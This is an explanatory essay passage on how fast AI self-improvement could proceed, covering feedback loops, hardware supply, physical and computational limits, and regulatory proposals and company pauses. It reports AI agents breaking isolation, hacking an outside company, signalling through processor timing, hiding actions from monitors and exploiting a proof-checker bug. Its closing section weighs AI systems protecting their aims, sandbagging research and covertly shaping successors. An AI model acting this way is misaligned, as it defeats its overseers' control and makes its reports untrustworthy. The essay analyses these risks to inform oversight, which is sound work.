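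| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

If the first training run takes 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long. Davidson thinks it would then be unlikely to finish within ten months, unless AI systems could improve a great deal without being retrained.

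Both calculations assume that training time can keep falling. Fewer than seven halvings would cut it from 100 days to one, but only if a company could split the work among enough chips at once. Davidson acknowledges that otherwise retraining could cause a much longer delay. Each training step also starts from the result of the last, so training must take some minimum time. Experiments on large models have the same problem, and people may want to test each new system before it designs the next.

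Progress could still be very fast if the minimum time per round were short. If each round took a week and improved capability by 10 percent, capability would grow about 140-fold in a year, provided the gains didn't shrink.

### Three loops with different delays

AI can also improve the chips it runs on and help build more of them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, separates these two feedback loops from the one in software. The table gives the main delay in each loop and the paper's very rough estimates of the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation.

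| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Chance together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | Research at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Mining, building factories and running them | Years to build a factory | 80% | 90% |

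These estimates leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

The three authors expect the loops to start in the order shown. Chip research is mostly thinking, like software research, but much of the knowledge passes from expert to apprentice at firms outside the AI industry, which makes it hard to collect as training data. The work is also more varied than in software, and engineers have to test new designs in the physical world. Chip production would come last because it needs advanced robots, and robotics has improved relatively slowly.

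The slowest loops are the most likely to accelerate. Chip research has given good returns, with an *r* of about 5. In chip production, twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and factories, as long as raw materials lasted. If the robots also improved their own design, each round would more than double output.

A feedback loop can accelerate for a long time before it becomes fast. Suppose the first round of factory building takes three years and each later round takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The first ten rounds would take almost 20 years, and the eleventh would still take about a year.

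Faster thinking shortens only part of a round. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined AI systems taking over the research that doubles the speed of computers. Each doubling would also double the speed of the researchers, so each round would take half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's example. But suppose the first round takes 18 months for design and six months for manufacturing, and only design gets faster. The first four rounds would then take 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months, and no round would ever take less than six.

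Better factories could shorten the manufacturing too, and Forethought expects AI to reduce all of these delays to some extent. One of its scenarios starts with a quick software explosion that slows after efficiency improves about a thousandfold. Chips and factories then produce a second acceleration, which begins slowly. In another, software and chip research are too weak even together to accelerate progress, which continues at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 until automated factories gradually speed it up.

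### How money connects the loops

AI companies can use the revenue from better models to buy more chips without waiting for automated factories. The number of automated researchers depends on chips as well as software, so these purchases could speed up software progress that would otherwise slow down. Suppose *r* is 0.7, so that progress would slow down with a fixed number of chips. In the growth model that Chan and colleagues use, it would instead speed up if each doubling of software quality also brought in enough money for at least 35 percent more chips.

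If software efficiency triples every year, the supply of chips needs to grow only about 1.6-fold a year to meet that condition. If efficiency tripled every month, the supply would have to grow about 1.6-fold every month. Revenue might grow that fast, but chipmakers couldn't expand their factories that quickly.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these links across the whole economy. Progress in one research field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research and compute. In the model, growth becomes faster than exponential if these two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, output goes to infinity within six years.

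The same four economists describe the results for general readers in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector with AI would be enough for explosive growth, and automating 8 percent would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because hardware research has had high returns.

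Those thresholds look low because the calculations assume that abundant work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others. The four economists say this themselves, and they consider bottlenecks important in the real economy, though they think fast enough automation could overcome them. They add that if the feedback is only just strong enough, output could take many decades to go to infinity.

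Another problem with the six-year result is that new chip factories take years to build. Six years would allow only a few rounds of construction, and by Ord's argument, growth can't become infinite in so few rounds. The simulation is better evidence that weak loops can strengthen one another than it is for any particular takeoff date.

### How fast hardware can grow now

Tadepalli holds the number of chips fixed in his model because he thinks hardware is unlikely to become part of the feedback loop on the short timescales that worry people most. But the supply of hardware is already growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In January, Epoch AI had estimated that the world's total AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months,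 or growing about 3.3-fold a year. The total can't keep growing faster than sales for long, so its growth will slow to about 2.5-fold a year unless sales grow faster.

Individual suppliers can grow much faster for a while. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the total computing power of the Google-designed TPU chips that Broadcom shipped doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, reaching the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. The number of chips rose by only about 65 percent, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful designs.

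**Memory and packaging.** An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of fast memory, joined by a process called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI, packaging was the first major bottleneck, from late 2024 to early 2025. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90 percent of the world's supply of advanced packaging and this type of memory, measured by value. They can take little more from other buyers, so further growth depends on new production. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 to 63 percent of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025. That could reflect a shortage, but newer chips may also contain more memory.

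**Electricity.** By January 2026, the world's AI hardware had a power capacity comparable to New York State's peak electricity use. If computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be about 16 times as large after three more years. Even if chips became four times as efficient in that time, AI would still need four times as much power. Developers would have to build more power stations, grid connections and data centres, often against local opposition.

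**Capital.** Compute already accounts for most of AI companies' expenses, according to a February 2026 analysis from Epoch AI. A company can't free up much more money for chips by cutting other costs, so it needs higher revenue or more investment. If AI revenue suddenly tripled, much of the extra money would at first go into higher chip prices, because memory and packaging makers couldn't triple their output until they built new factories.

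## What physics and computation allow at most

Companies can relieve shortages of memory, electricity and capital by building and spending more, but they can't remove physical limits that way. The distance to the final ceiling affects progress long before anyone reaches it. In Davidson and Houlden's model, *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches its ceiling. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings in software quality, and progress slows from then on. If it starts at 3.6, progress keeps accelerating for almost three quarters of the doublings.

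### How far software could improve

The human brain is the best evidence that AI could learn far more efficiently. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 200 million words in 20 years, while developers train leading models on more than 10 trillion tokens, tens of thousands of times as many. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so 30 years of learning takes about 5,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly the electricity an American home uses in six months.

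Forethought estimates the room for better software much as Davidson and Houlden did, by comparing AI training with the roughly 10^24 operations a brain performs while learning. If the first AI system as capable as top human experts takes 10^29 operations to train, matching the brain's efficiency would be a 10^5-fold gain. Software might then improve on the brain by a further factor of about 10^7, for a total gain of about a trillionfold (10^12). This estimate covers only training efficiency.

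Both gains are uncertain. Nobody knows how many computer operations equal one signal between two neurons, so the estimate of the first gain could be far off. No example supports the second. Even if the first is right, Davidson and Houlden's range for the second means the total could be anywhere from 10^9 to 10^15.

The brain also had a head start, because evolution spent hundreds of millions of years shaping how brains learn. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so it can't pass on much detailed knowledge, but it may encode a very good learning method. The brain shows that such a method exists, but finding one could still take researchers a lot of effort and computation.

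Theory sets an upper bound on how much any learner can get from its data. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes an idealised agent called AIXI. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives simpler explanations more weight, and chooses the actions with the best expected results. No agent can do better on average across all computable environments. But no computer can run AIXI, and brute-force approximations need rapidly growing amounts of compute for steady gains. The theory therefore doesn't establish how close a practical machine could get.

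### The minimum energy of a computation

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that some of the heat computers produce is unavoidable. To erase a bit, a device must set it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. Two possible states become one, which makes the device more orderly, so the second law of thermodynamics requires its surroundings to become less orderly by at least as much. They do this by absorbing heat. The minimum energy is:

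E = k × T × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, erasing a bit takes at least 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws about 700 watts. Each operation therefore takes about 7 × 10^−13 joules, 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. But a single multiplication passes through many logic gates, and ordinary gates erase bits, so the room for improvement depends on how many bits each operation erases.

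| Bits erased per operation | Minimum energy (joules) | Possible gain over an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 × 10^−21 | 240 million |
| 100 | 2.9 × 10^−19 | 2.4 million |
| 1,000 | 2.9 × 10^−18 | 240,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 × 10^−17 | 24,000 |

Forethought estimates that chips could improve about a millionfold, but only about a hundredfold without moving beyond the present kind of chip. According to Genewein and colleagues, compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. At that pace, a hundredfold improvement would take about 11 years and a millionfold improvement about 34. AI might speed this up, but to get past the first hundredfold it would have to invent a replacement for today's transistors.

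Cooling the chips doesn't reduce the total energy needed. Landauer's minimum, the least energy that erasing a bit can take, falls with the temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator uses up all the energy saved. Reversible computing might get below this minimum by never erasing anything. A reversible computer keeps its intermediate results and later undoes them step by step, which takes extra time and memory, and nobody has built a practical one.

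### Heat and the speed of light

Most of an H100's heat comes from a processor of about 8 square centimetres, which gives off roughly ten times as much heat per square centimetre as a kitchen hotplate. Heat is harder to remove from larger machines. If a solid block of chips doubles in length, width and height, it holds eight times as many chips but has only four times the surface through which heat can escape. Engineers can pump coolant through the block or spread the chips out, but then signals have further to travel.

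Light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so it crosses a data centre one kilometre wide in 5 millionths of a second. A 2-gigahertz processor goes through 10,000 cycles in that time. A signal takes longer to cross a brain. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so crossing 15 centimetres takes about 1.5 thousandths of a second. The table shows how wide a machine could be if signals had to cross it as fast, relative to its speed of thought, as they cross a brain.

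| Speed of thought compared with a brain | Time for a signal to cross | Greatest width of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.5 milliseconds | 300 kilometres |
| 1,000 times as fast | 1.5 microseconds | 300 metres |
| 1 million times as fast | 1.5 nanoseconds | 30 centimetres |

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore (2011) argues that these delays wouldn't matter for the first few powers of ten of speed-up, because brains had to rely on slow chemical signals and it would be a strange coincidence if faster materials ran into the speed of light almost immediately. The table supports this up to a thousandfold speed-up, which is about the size of the explosion Loosemore has in mind. At a millionfold, the machine would have to fit into a box 30 centimetres wide, where removing the heat would be hardest.

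Light-speed delays would add little time to today's training runs. Suppose a run takes a million steps, and in each step the chips send messages back and forth across a one-kilometre building a thousand times. The messages would spend less than three hours in transit, while a large run takes about three months. Limited bandwidth is a more immediate problem. Genewein and colleagues warn that as models grow, moving data between memory and processors, or between chips, can take longer than the calculations.

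### Room in all three loops

More chips can multiply the gains from better software and better chips. Forethought estimates that chip production could grow about 10^5-fold using energy captured on Earth, and another 10^9-fold if machines in space captured all the Sun's energy. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so each tenfold increase equals about a year of progress at that rate.

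| Source of growth | Room for growth | Years of recent progress | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10^12 | 12 | 12 |
| Chip technology | 10^6 | 6 | 18 |
| Chip production on Earth | 10^5 | 5 | 23 |
| Chip production with all the Sun's energy | 10^9 | 9 | 32 |

A thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently been enough for a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that continued, software alone would allow about four more such steps. The conversion from compute to capability is the weakest part of the estimate, because each further thousandfold increase might add less than the last at levels of compute nobody has observed.

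The world's AI hardware had a power capacity of roughly 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. The figure for Earth, 10^5 times as much, would be about 150 times humanity's total energy use. If that power came from nuclear fusion, the waste heat would average about 6 watts per square metre of the planet's surface, more than the warming effect of all the greenhouse gases people have added to the air. The climate could therefore limit computing on Earth well before the energy supply did.

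Physics might also allow this growth to be very fast. Forethought suggests that effective compute could conceivably double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as now. As evidence that factories could work that fast, it cites fruit flies, since a pair can produce about 200 adults in eight days, each with a new brain. This shows that matter can assemble itself into small computers that quickly, but a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and a general-purpose chip may take much longer to make.

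### Are the problems themselves too hard?

Some critics expect the mathematics of computation to stop self-improvement much earlier. To design a chip, engineers must place its components so that the wires between them are short. Problems of this kind are usually NP-hard, which means that with every known method, the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows explosively with the size of the problem. If every extra component doubles the time, a computer a million times as fast can handle only 20 more components in the same time. Smarter machines would then make only slightly better chips, and their progress would resemble Felten's logarithm.

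Nobody has proved that these problems are as hard as they seem, and in October 2026 AI systems overturned a common assumption about one of them, 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to determine whether a set of yes-or-no variables can meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves up to three of the variables. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999, the worst-case time needed grows by at least some fixed factor with each added variable. OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-written algorithm whose worst-case time grows slightly more slowly than that.

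On the day OpenAI announced its proof, it had been checked only by computer, in the formal language Lean. The three specialists who had agreed to examine it warned that their involvement was not a certification, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. In November, *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) still described the results as claims. By then Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, a group based at MIT, had treated the Exponential Time Hypothesis as false in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026). They showed that most of the conclusions computer scientists had drawn from it also follow, in slightly weaker form, from an older hypothesis that the new algorithms don't contradict.

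The new algorithms have no practical use. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, a preprint written with Anthropic's own models, Majdoddin (2026) calculates how large a problem must be before Anthropic's method beats the best older ones. Even after several improvements, a problem with as many conditions as variables would need about 2^420 conditions, while the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. AI has moved a theoretical boundary that experts had trusted for 27 years, but hard cases of 3-SAT are as hard as before at any size anyone could write down.

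The better reply to the critics is that chip designers rarely need perfect answers or face the worst cases. Genewein and colleagues give the example of chess. Even a superintelligence couldn't search every line of play to prove its moves were perfect, but today's programs play very well without doing so. Typical cases can also be much easier than the worst. In 2006 mathematicians found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points from a chip-making problem, although finding shortest routes of this kind is NP-hard.

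This reply is convincing for most engineering, since people have designed chips with billions of transistors under the same mathematical limits. But it also suggests that some tasks leave little room for improvement. If present methods already lay out a chip's wires within 5 percent of the shortest possible length, no intelligence can shorten them by more than 5 percent. Larger gains would require a different kind of chip.

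Approximation doesn't always work either. In a 3-SAT problem with three different variables in every condition, random answers meet seven eighths of the conditions on average. Reliably doing noticeably better is NP-hard, even when some set of answers meets them all. In code-breaking, a nearly correct key is usually useless, and designers choose ciphers that are hard to break in typical cases. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* notes that the new algorithms don't directly break existing encryption. Genewein and colleagues write that theorists know little about which problems lack good approximations, and that for many problems the only way to find out may be to look for an approximation and run it.

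### What a superintelligence could not foresee

Genewein and colleagues would call an AI superintelligent only if it outperformed tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It would have to do this in nearly all fields, and perhaps ten times as fast. They say such an AI would still not be all-knowing or all-powerful, and that nobody can tell today whether it could cure ageing or restore the climate of 1800.

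Extra intelligence does little to extend forecasts of chaotic systems, because small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days and starts at 1/32 of the size that would make the forecast useless. The forecast then stays useful for five doublings, or ten days. Halving the initial error adds two days, and reducing it a thousandfold adds only about 20.

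If forecasters halve the error by halving their model's grid spacing in all three dimensions and the length of its time steps, they need 16 times as much computing. Doing this ten times takes about 10^12 times as much, so using all of Forethought's estimated room for better software would add less than three weeks of foresight. The real gain is probably smaller, because errors in small eddies grow much faster, and meteorologists often put the limit for forecasting daily weather at about two weeks. Faster computers also can't supply missing measurements.

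A superintelligence could partly get around this limit by predicting averages, as climate scientists do, or by correcting its course often instead of planning far ahead. Chaos in the outside world would hardly slow research on AI software, because developers can run an experiment and measure the result. It would be a bigger obstacle for an AI that tried to plan the course of an economy or a war years in advance.

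### Which limits could bind early

None of the physical limits is close enough to stop years of AI progress from happening in months. Landauer's minimum, the speed of light and the Sun's output would matter only after growth of many thousandfold or far more. Today's kind of chip could stop improving after about a hundredfold gain, but that would slow an explosion driven by hardware, not one driven by software. Software progress would hit an early limit only if its ceiling were much lower than Forethought's estimate, or if something other than physics held it back.

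Genewein and colleagues suggest two candidates. One is that it is hard to tell whether a new system is better. In principle, a machine could wait to change itself until it had proved that the change was an improvement. But Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof within a given formal system, so the machine might have to reject good changes. In practice, developers test their systems instead, and tests can fail too. In one study, AI agents given a set of conjectures to prove found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let them replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, though some agents reported it and organised a boycott. A loop that rewarded such proofs would make systems better at cheating, and people can't easily check the work of systems that know more than they do.

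The other possible limit is that AI trained on human writing may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a model trained only on texts from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. If so, AI would need to discover new concepts through experiments, whose speed is limited by the physical world. The algorithms for 3-SAT are some evidence against a strict version of this idea, but people had already posed that problem in terms they had invented.

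Even if individual AI systems stopped improving near the human level, cheaper computing would let companies run ever larger groups of them, and those groups might outperform any human organisation. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the cost of a fixed AI task fell fourfold a year, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years and just under $1,000 in ten.

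## Whether people, or the machines themselves, would hold the process back

An AI company could decide to stop the research long before it reached any physical limit. A government could order it to stop, or the AI systems doing the research might refuse to continue. Chalmers counted such choices among the "defeaters" that could prevent an intelligence explosion.

People have several reasons to slow down. Chan and colleagues fear that an explosion would weaken people's control of AI systems, let whoever led it overpower everyone else, and leave society too little time to adapt. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient.

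### Proposals for governments

Companies use their newest AI systems internally before they sell them, so research could become largely automated without outsiders knowing. Chan and colleagues say that current reporting laws don't cover this properly. They want companies to give governments and outside auditors standard figures, such as the share of research contributions that AI makes and how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving. They also want companies to report incidents and explain how they decide to give AI systems a larger role.

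Auditors could test a new system before the company uses it for research, or work inside the company permanently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps resident inspectors at power plants.

A government could also limit how far capabilities may rise in a given period, or require proof of adequate safety measures before research continues. A cap on capabilities needs a reliable way to measure them. METR's time horizon is currently a poor choice, because the strongest models are near the top of what its tasks can measure. OpenAI prefers perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). But a model's ability to predict text may not improve at the same rate as its ability to do research, especially if most of its gains come from further training.

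Chan and colleagues propose agreements between states to slow AI research, with technical means of verifying compliance. Governments could monitor the data centres that run automated research and prepare ways to pause particular jobs there. They also warn that a government could abuse these powers, for instance by slowing down every company except a favoured one.

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare all this in advance, because an explosion would outpace normal lawmaking. If AI progress became ten times as fast, a law that took a year to pass would arrive after what used to be ten years of progress.

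### A minimum length for each round

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law with five elements, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes the limit as a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, meant to stop a model from immediately building its own successor. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier", it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable.

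A waiting period sets a minimum generation time, and Ord considers generation time very important to the shape of an explosion. The table shows the most that capability could grow in a year if each round doubled it and everything except the waiting took no time.

| Wait after each new model | Most rounds in a year | Greatest growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit |
| 14 days | 26 | 67 million-fold |
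| 60 days | 6 | 64-fold |
| 90 days | 4 | 16-fold |

A 14-day wait would rule out growth to infinity in finite time but still allow an enormous explosion. A 90-day wait would limit growth to 16-fold a year. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so by that measure progress would stay fairly close to its present pace.

But the waiting period doesn't limit how much a company can improve its AI in one round. Older models can keep working during the wait. A company might also avoid the rule by improving one model in many small steps, none of which counts as training a new one. The rule would need a clear definition of a new model and someone outside the company to apply it.

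### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking cybersecurity tests, supposedly in isolation from one another. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The largest run was still on hold on 18 August.

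OpenAI also began to monitor its most capable models more closely, which takes extra compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored. With that overhead, a fixed number of chips could run about a sixth fewer automated researchers. This would slow research for as long as the monitoring lasted, but a single sixfold gain in efficiency would far outweigh the loss.

On 20 September, OpenAI found that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that the models now practise on stored copies of web pages. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences. In one test, agents in separate environments with no network connection passed information to one another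 through tiny differences in processor timing.

Anthropic had planned to start the main training run of its next model in November, but put it off until January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers set by training) from theft and to work on alignment, or how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research continued, and Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its security by January.

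These cases show that a leading company can stop its most important training within days, without a law or an agreement with its rivals. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop for long. OpenAI's two pauses in training lasted 14 and 11 days, and each company judged for itself when it could safely resume. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the situation to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same.

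Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The company had already mentioned the delay in October in a document for investors, where false statements carry legal risk, so the post accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. But the delay had little effect that customers could see. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and two more models ten days before its November stock-market listing.

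Outsiders have gained some access. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are independent experts meant to see what an employee would see. President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. Amodei writes that it advocated similar steps across the industry, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators aren't getting full employee-like access, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Outside reviews can still find serious faults. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes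 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the reviewers hadn't verified this.

### Rivals, secrecy and visible hardware

A company that pauses loses ground to its competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company would fall even further behind during an explosion. If research ran at ten times today's pace, stopping for six weeks would mean giving up more than a year of progress at today's rate. Companies would therefore have the strongest reason to keep going when a pause would do the most to slow the explosion.

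Common rules would reduce the disadvantage of slowing down, because rivals would have to slow down too. OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. In September, Altman said companies needn't wait for legislation before they slow down. But in November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared standards. Amodei wants a law because voluntary measures won't bind everyone. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives push companies towards recklessness, but questions whether the industry should police itself, since Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow.

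A software explosion would also be hard to detect, because a new training method can be a few lines of code. Restrictions on new chips wouldn't prevent it, because it would use chips that companies already own. However, a large automated workforce needs a lot of computing power. The 20 million automated researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate would take all the compute OpenAI now uses to serve its customers. Few companies have that much, and they can't easily hide data centres that use as much electricity as a town.

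Inspectors could find AI companies' computers more easily than they could tell what the computers were doing. An AI agent writing a customer's program does much the same kind of work as one improving the software used to train AI. To tell them apart, inspectors would need access to company records or software, as well as to the buildings. This is a reason to prefer auditors inside the companies to rules enforced only from outside. It also makes an agreement between distrustful states harder to verify than one between American companies and their own government.

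Amodei thinks a full pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down a good deal without losing its lead. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones so closely. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, their Chinese rivals would have to wait that much longer to learn from it.

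Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead more, though less than one might expect. According to Cunningham and colleagues' figures, halving training compute lowers a model's ECI score by about 4.5 points, a little over a quarter of the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

The slipstream argument is fairly convincing for the next year or two, while Chinese companies still learn so much from American ones. It would be much weaker if a Chinese company automated its own research, because its AI systems could then make discoveries without following American work. The United States might be able to pause briefly before then without losing its lead, but a long pause would probably need an agreement with China.

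### Whether an AI system would want a successor

The usual argument for recursive self-improvement assumes that an AI system with almost any goal would want to become more capable. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky's co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says, "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will."

People worry that a machine smarter than they are might not share their aims. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Salib (2023) argues that an AI system should worry about its successor for the same reason. Suppose a system wants to cure a disease and retrains itself to become a better scientist. The training might also change what it wants. Salib points out that the new version would then not want to go back, because it would want to protect its new aims. The old version might hope to stop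 just before its aims changed, but it would need a reliable way to read them from the numbers inside the model, which researchers have not yet found.

The argument depends on which abilities AI systems gain first. On Lawfare's podcast, Salib said that recursive self-improvement is less dangerous than people usually think if AI systems learn to recognize the risk before they can improve themselves. A system that could improve itself but didn't understand the risk would go ahead, and so would one that already knew how to pass on its aims safely.

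Even a system that knew a smarter successor might not share its aims might still build one. Suppose the system has a 30 percent chance of achieving its aims as it is, while the successor would have a 90 percent chance of achieving them if it shared them and none if it didn't. Building the successor improves the odds if the chance that it shares those aims is more than one in three. But if the developer is about to replace the system anyway, the system's own chance of success might be only 3 percent, and any chance of shared aims above one in 30 would be enough. Salib's argument is therefore stronger for a secure system that expects to do well without improving than for one that expects its developer to shut it down.

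An AI system could also expand its abilities without changing its aims, by running more copies of itself or writing faster code to run the same model. These gains would eventually run out if the model never changed, but they could first speed up research a great deal, including research on how to build a successor with the same aims. Once the system had solved that problem, it might resume improving itself. In that case its reluctance would only delay an explosion, and many fast copies working on the problem might make the delay short.

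The most serious objection is that AI systems may not get to choose. Companies already tell their models to do AI research, and the models do it. If one model refused, its developer could train it to comply or use another model, and systems that cared little about preserving their aims would end up doing the work. Current models' ability to describe Salib's worry doesn't mean they have stable aims of their own to protect, since people have written about that worry at length.

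A system with such aims might pretend to cooperate if open refusal would be useless. It could do poor research on purpose, which would slow the loop, or secretly shape its successor to share its aims. Chan and colleagues warn that AI systems with aims their developers didn't intend could "poison" the development of later ones in this way.
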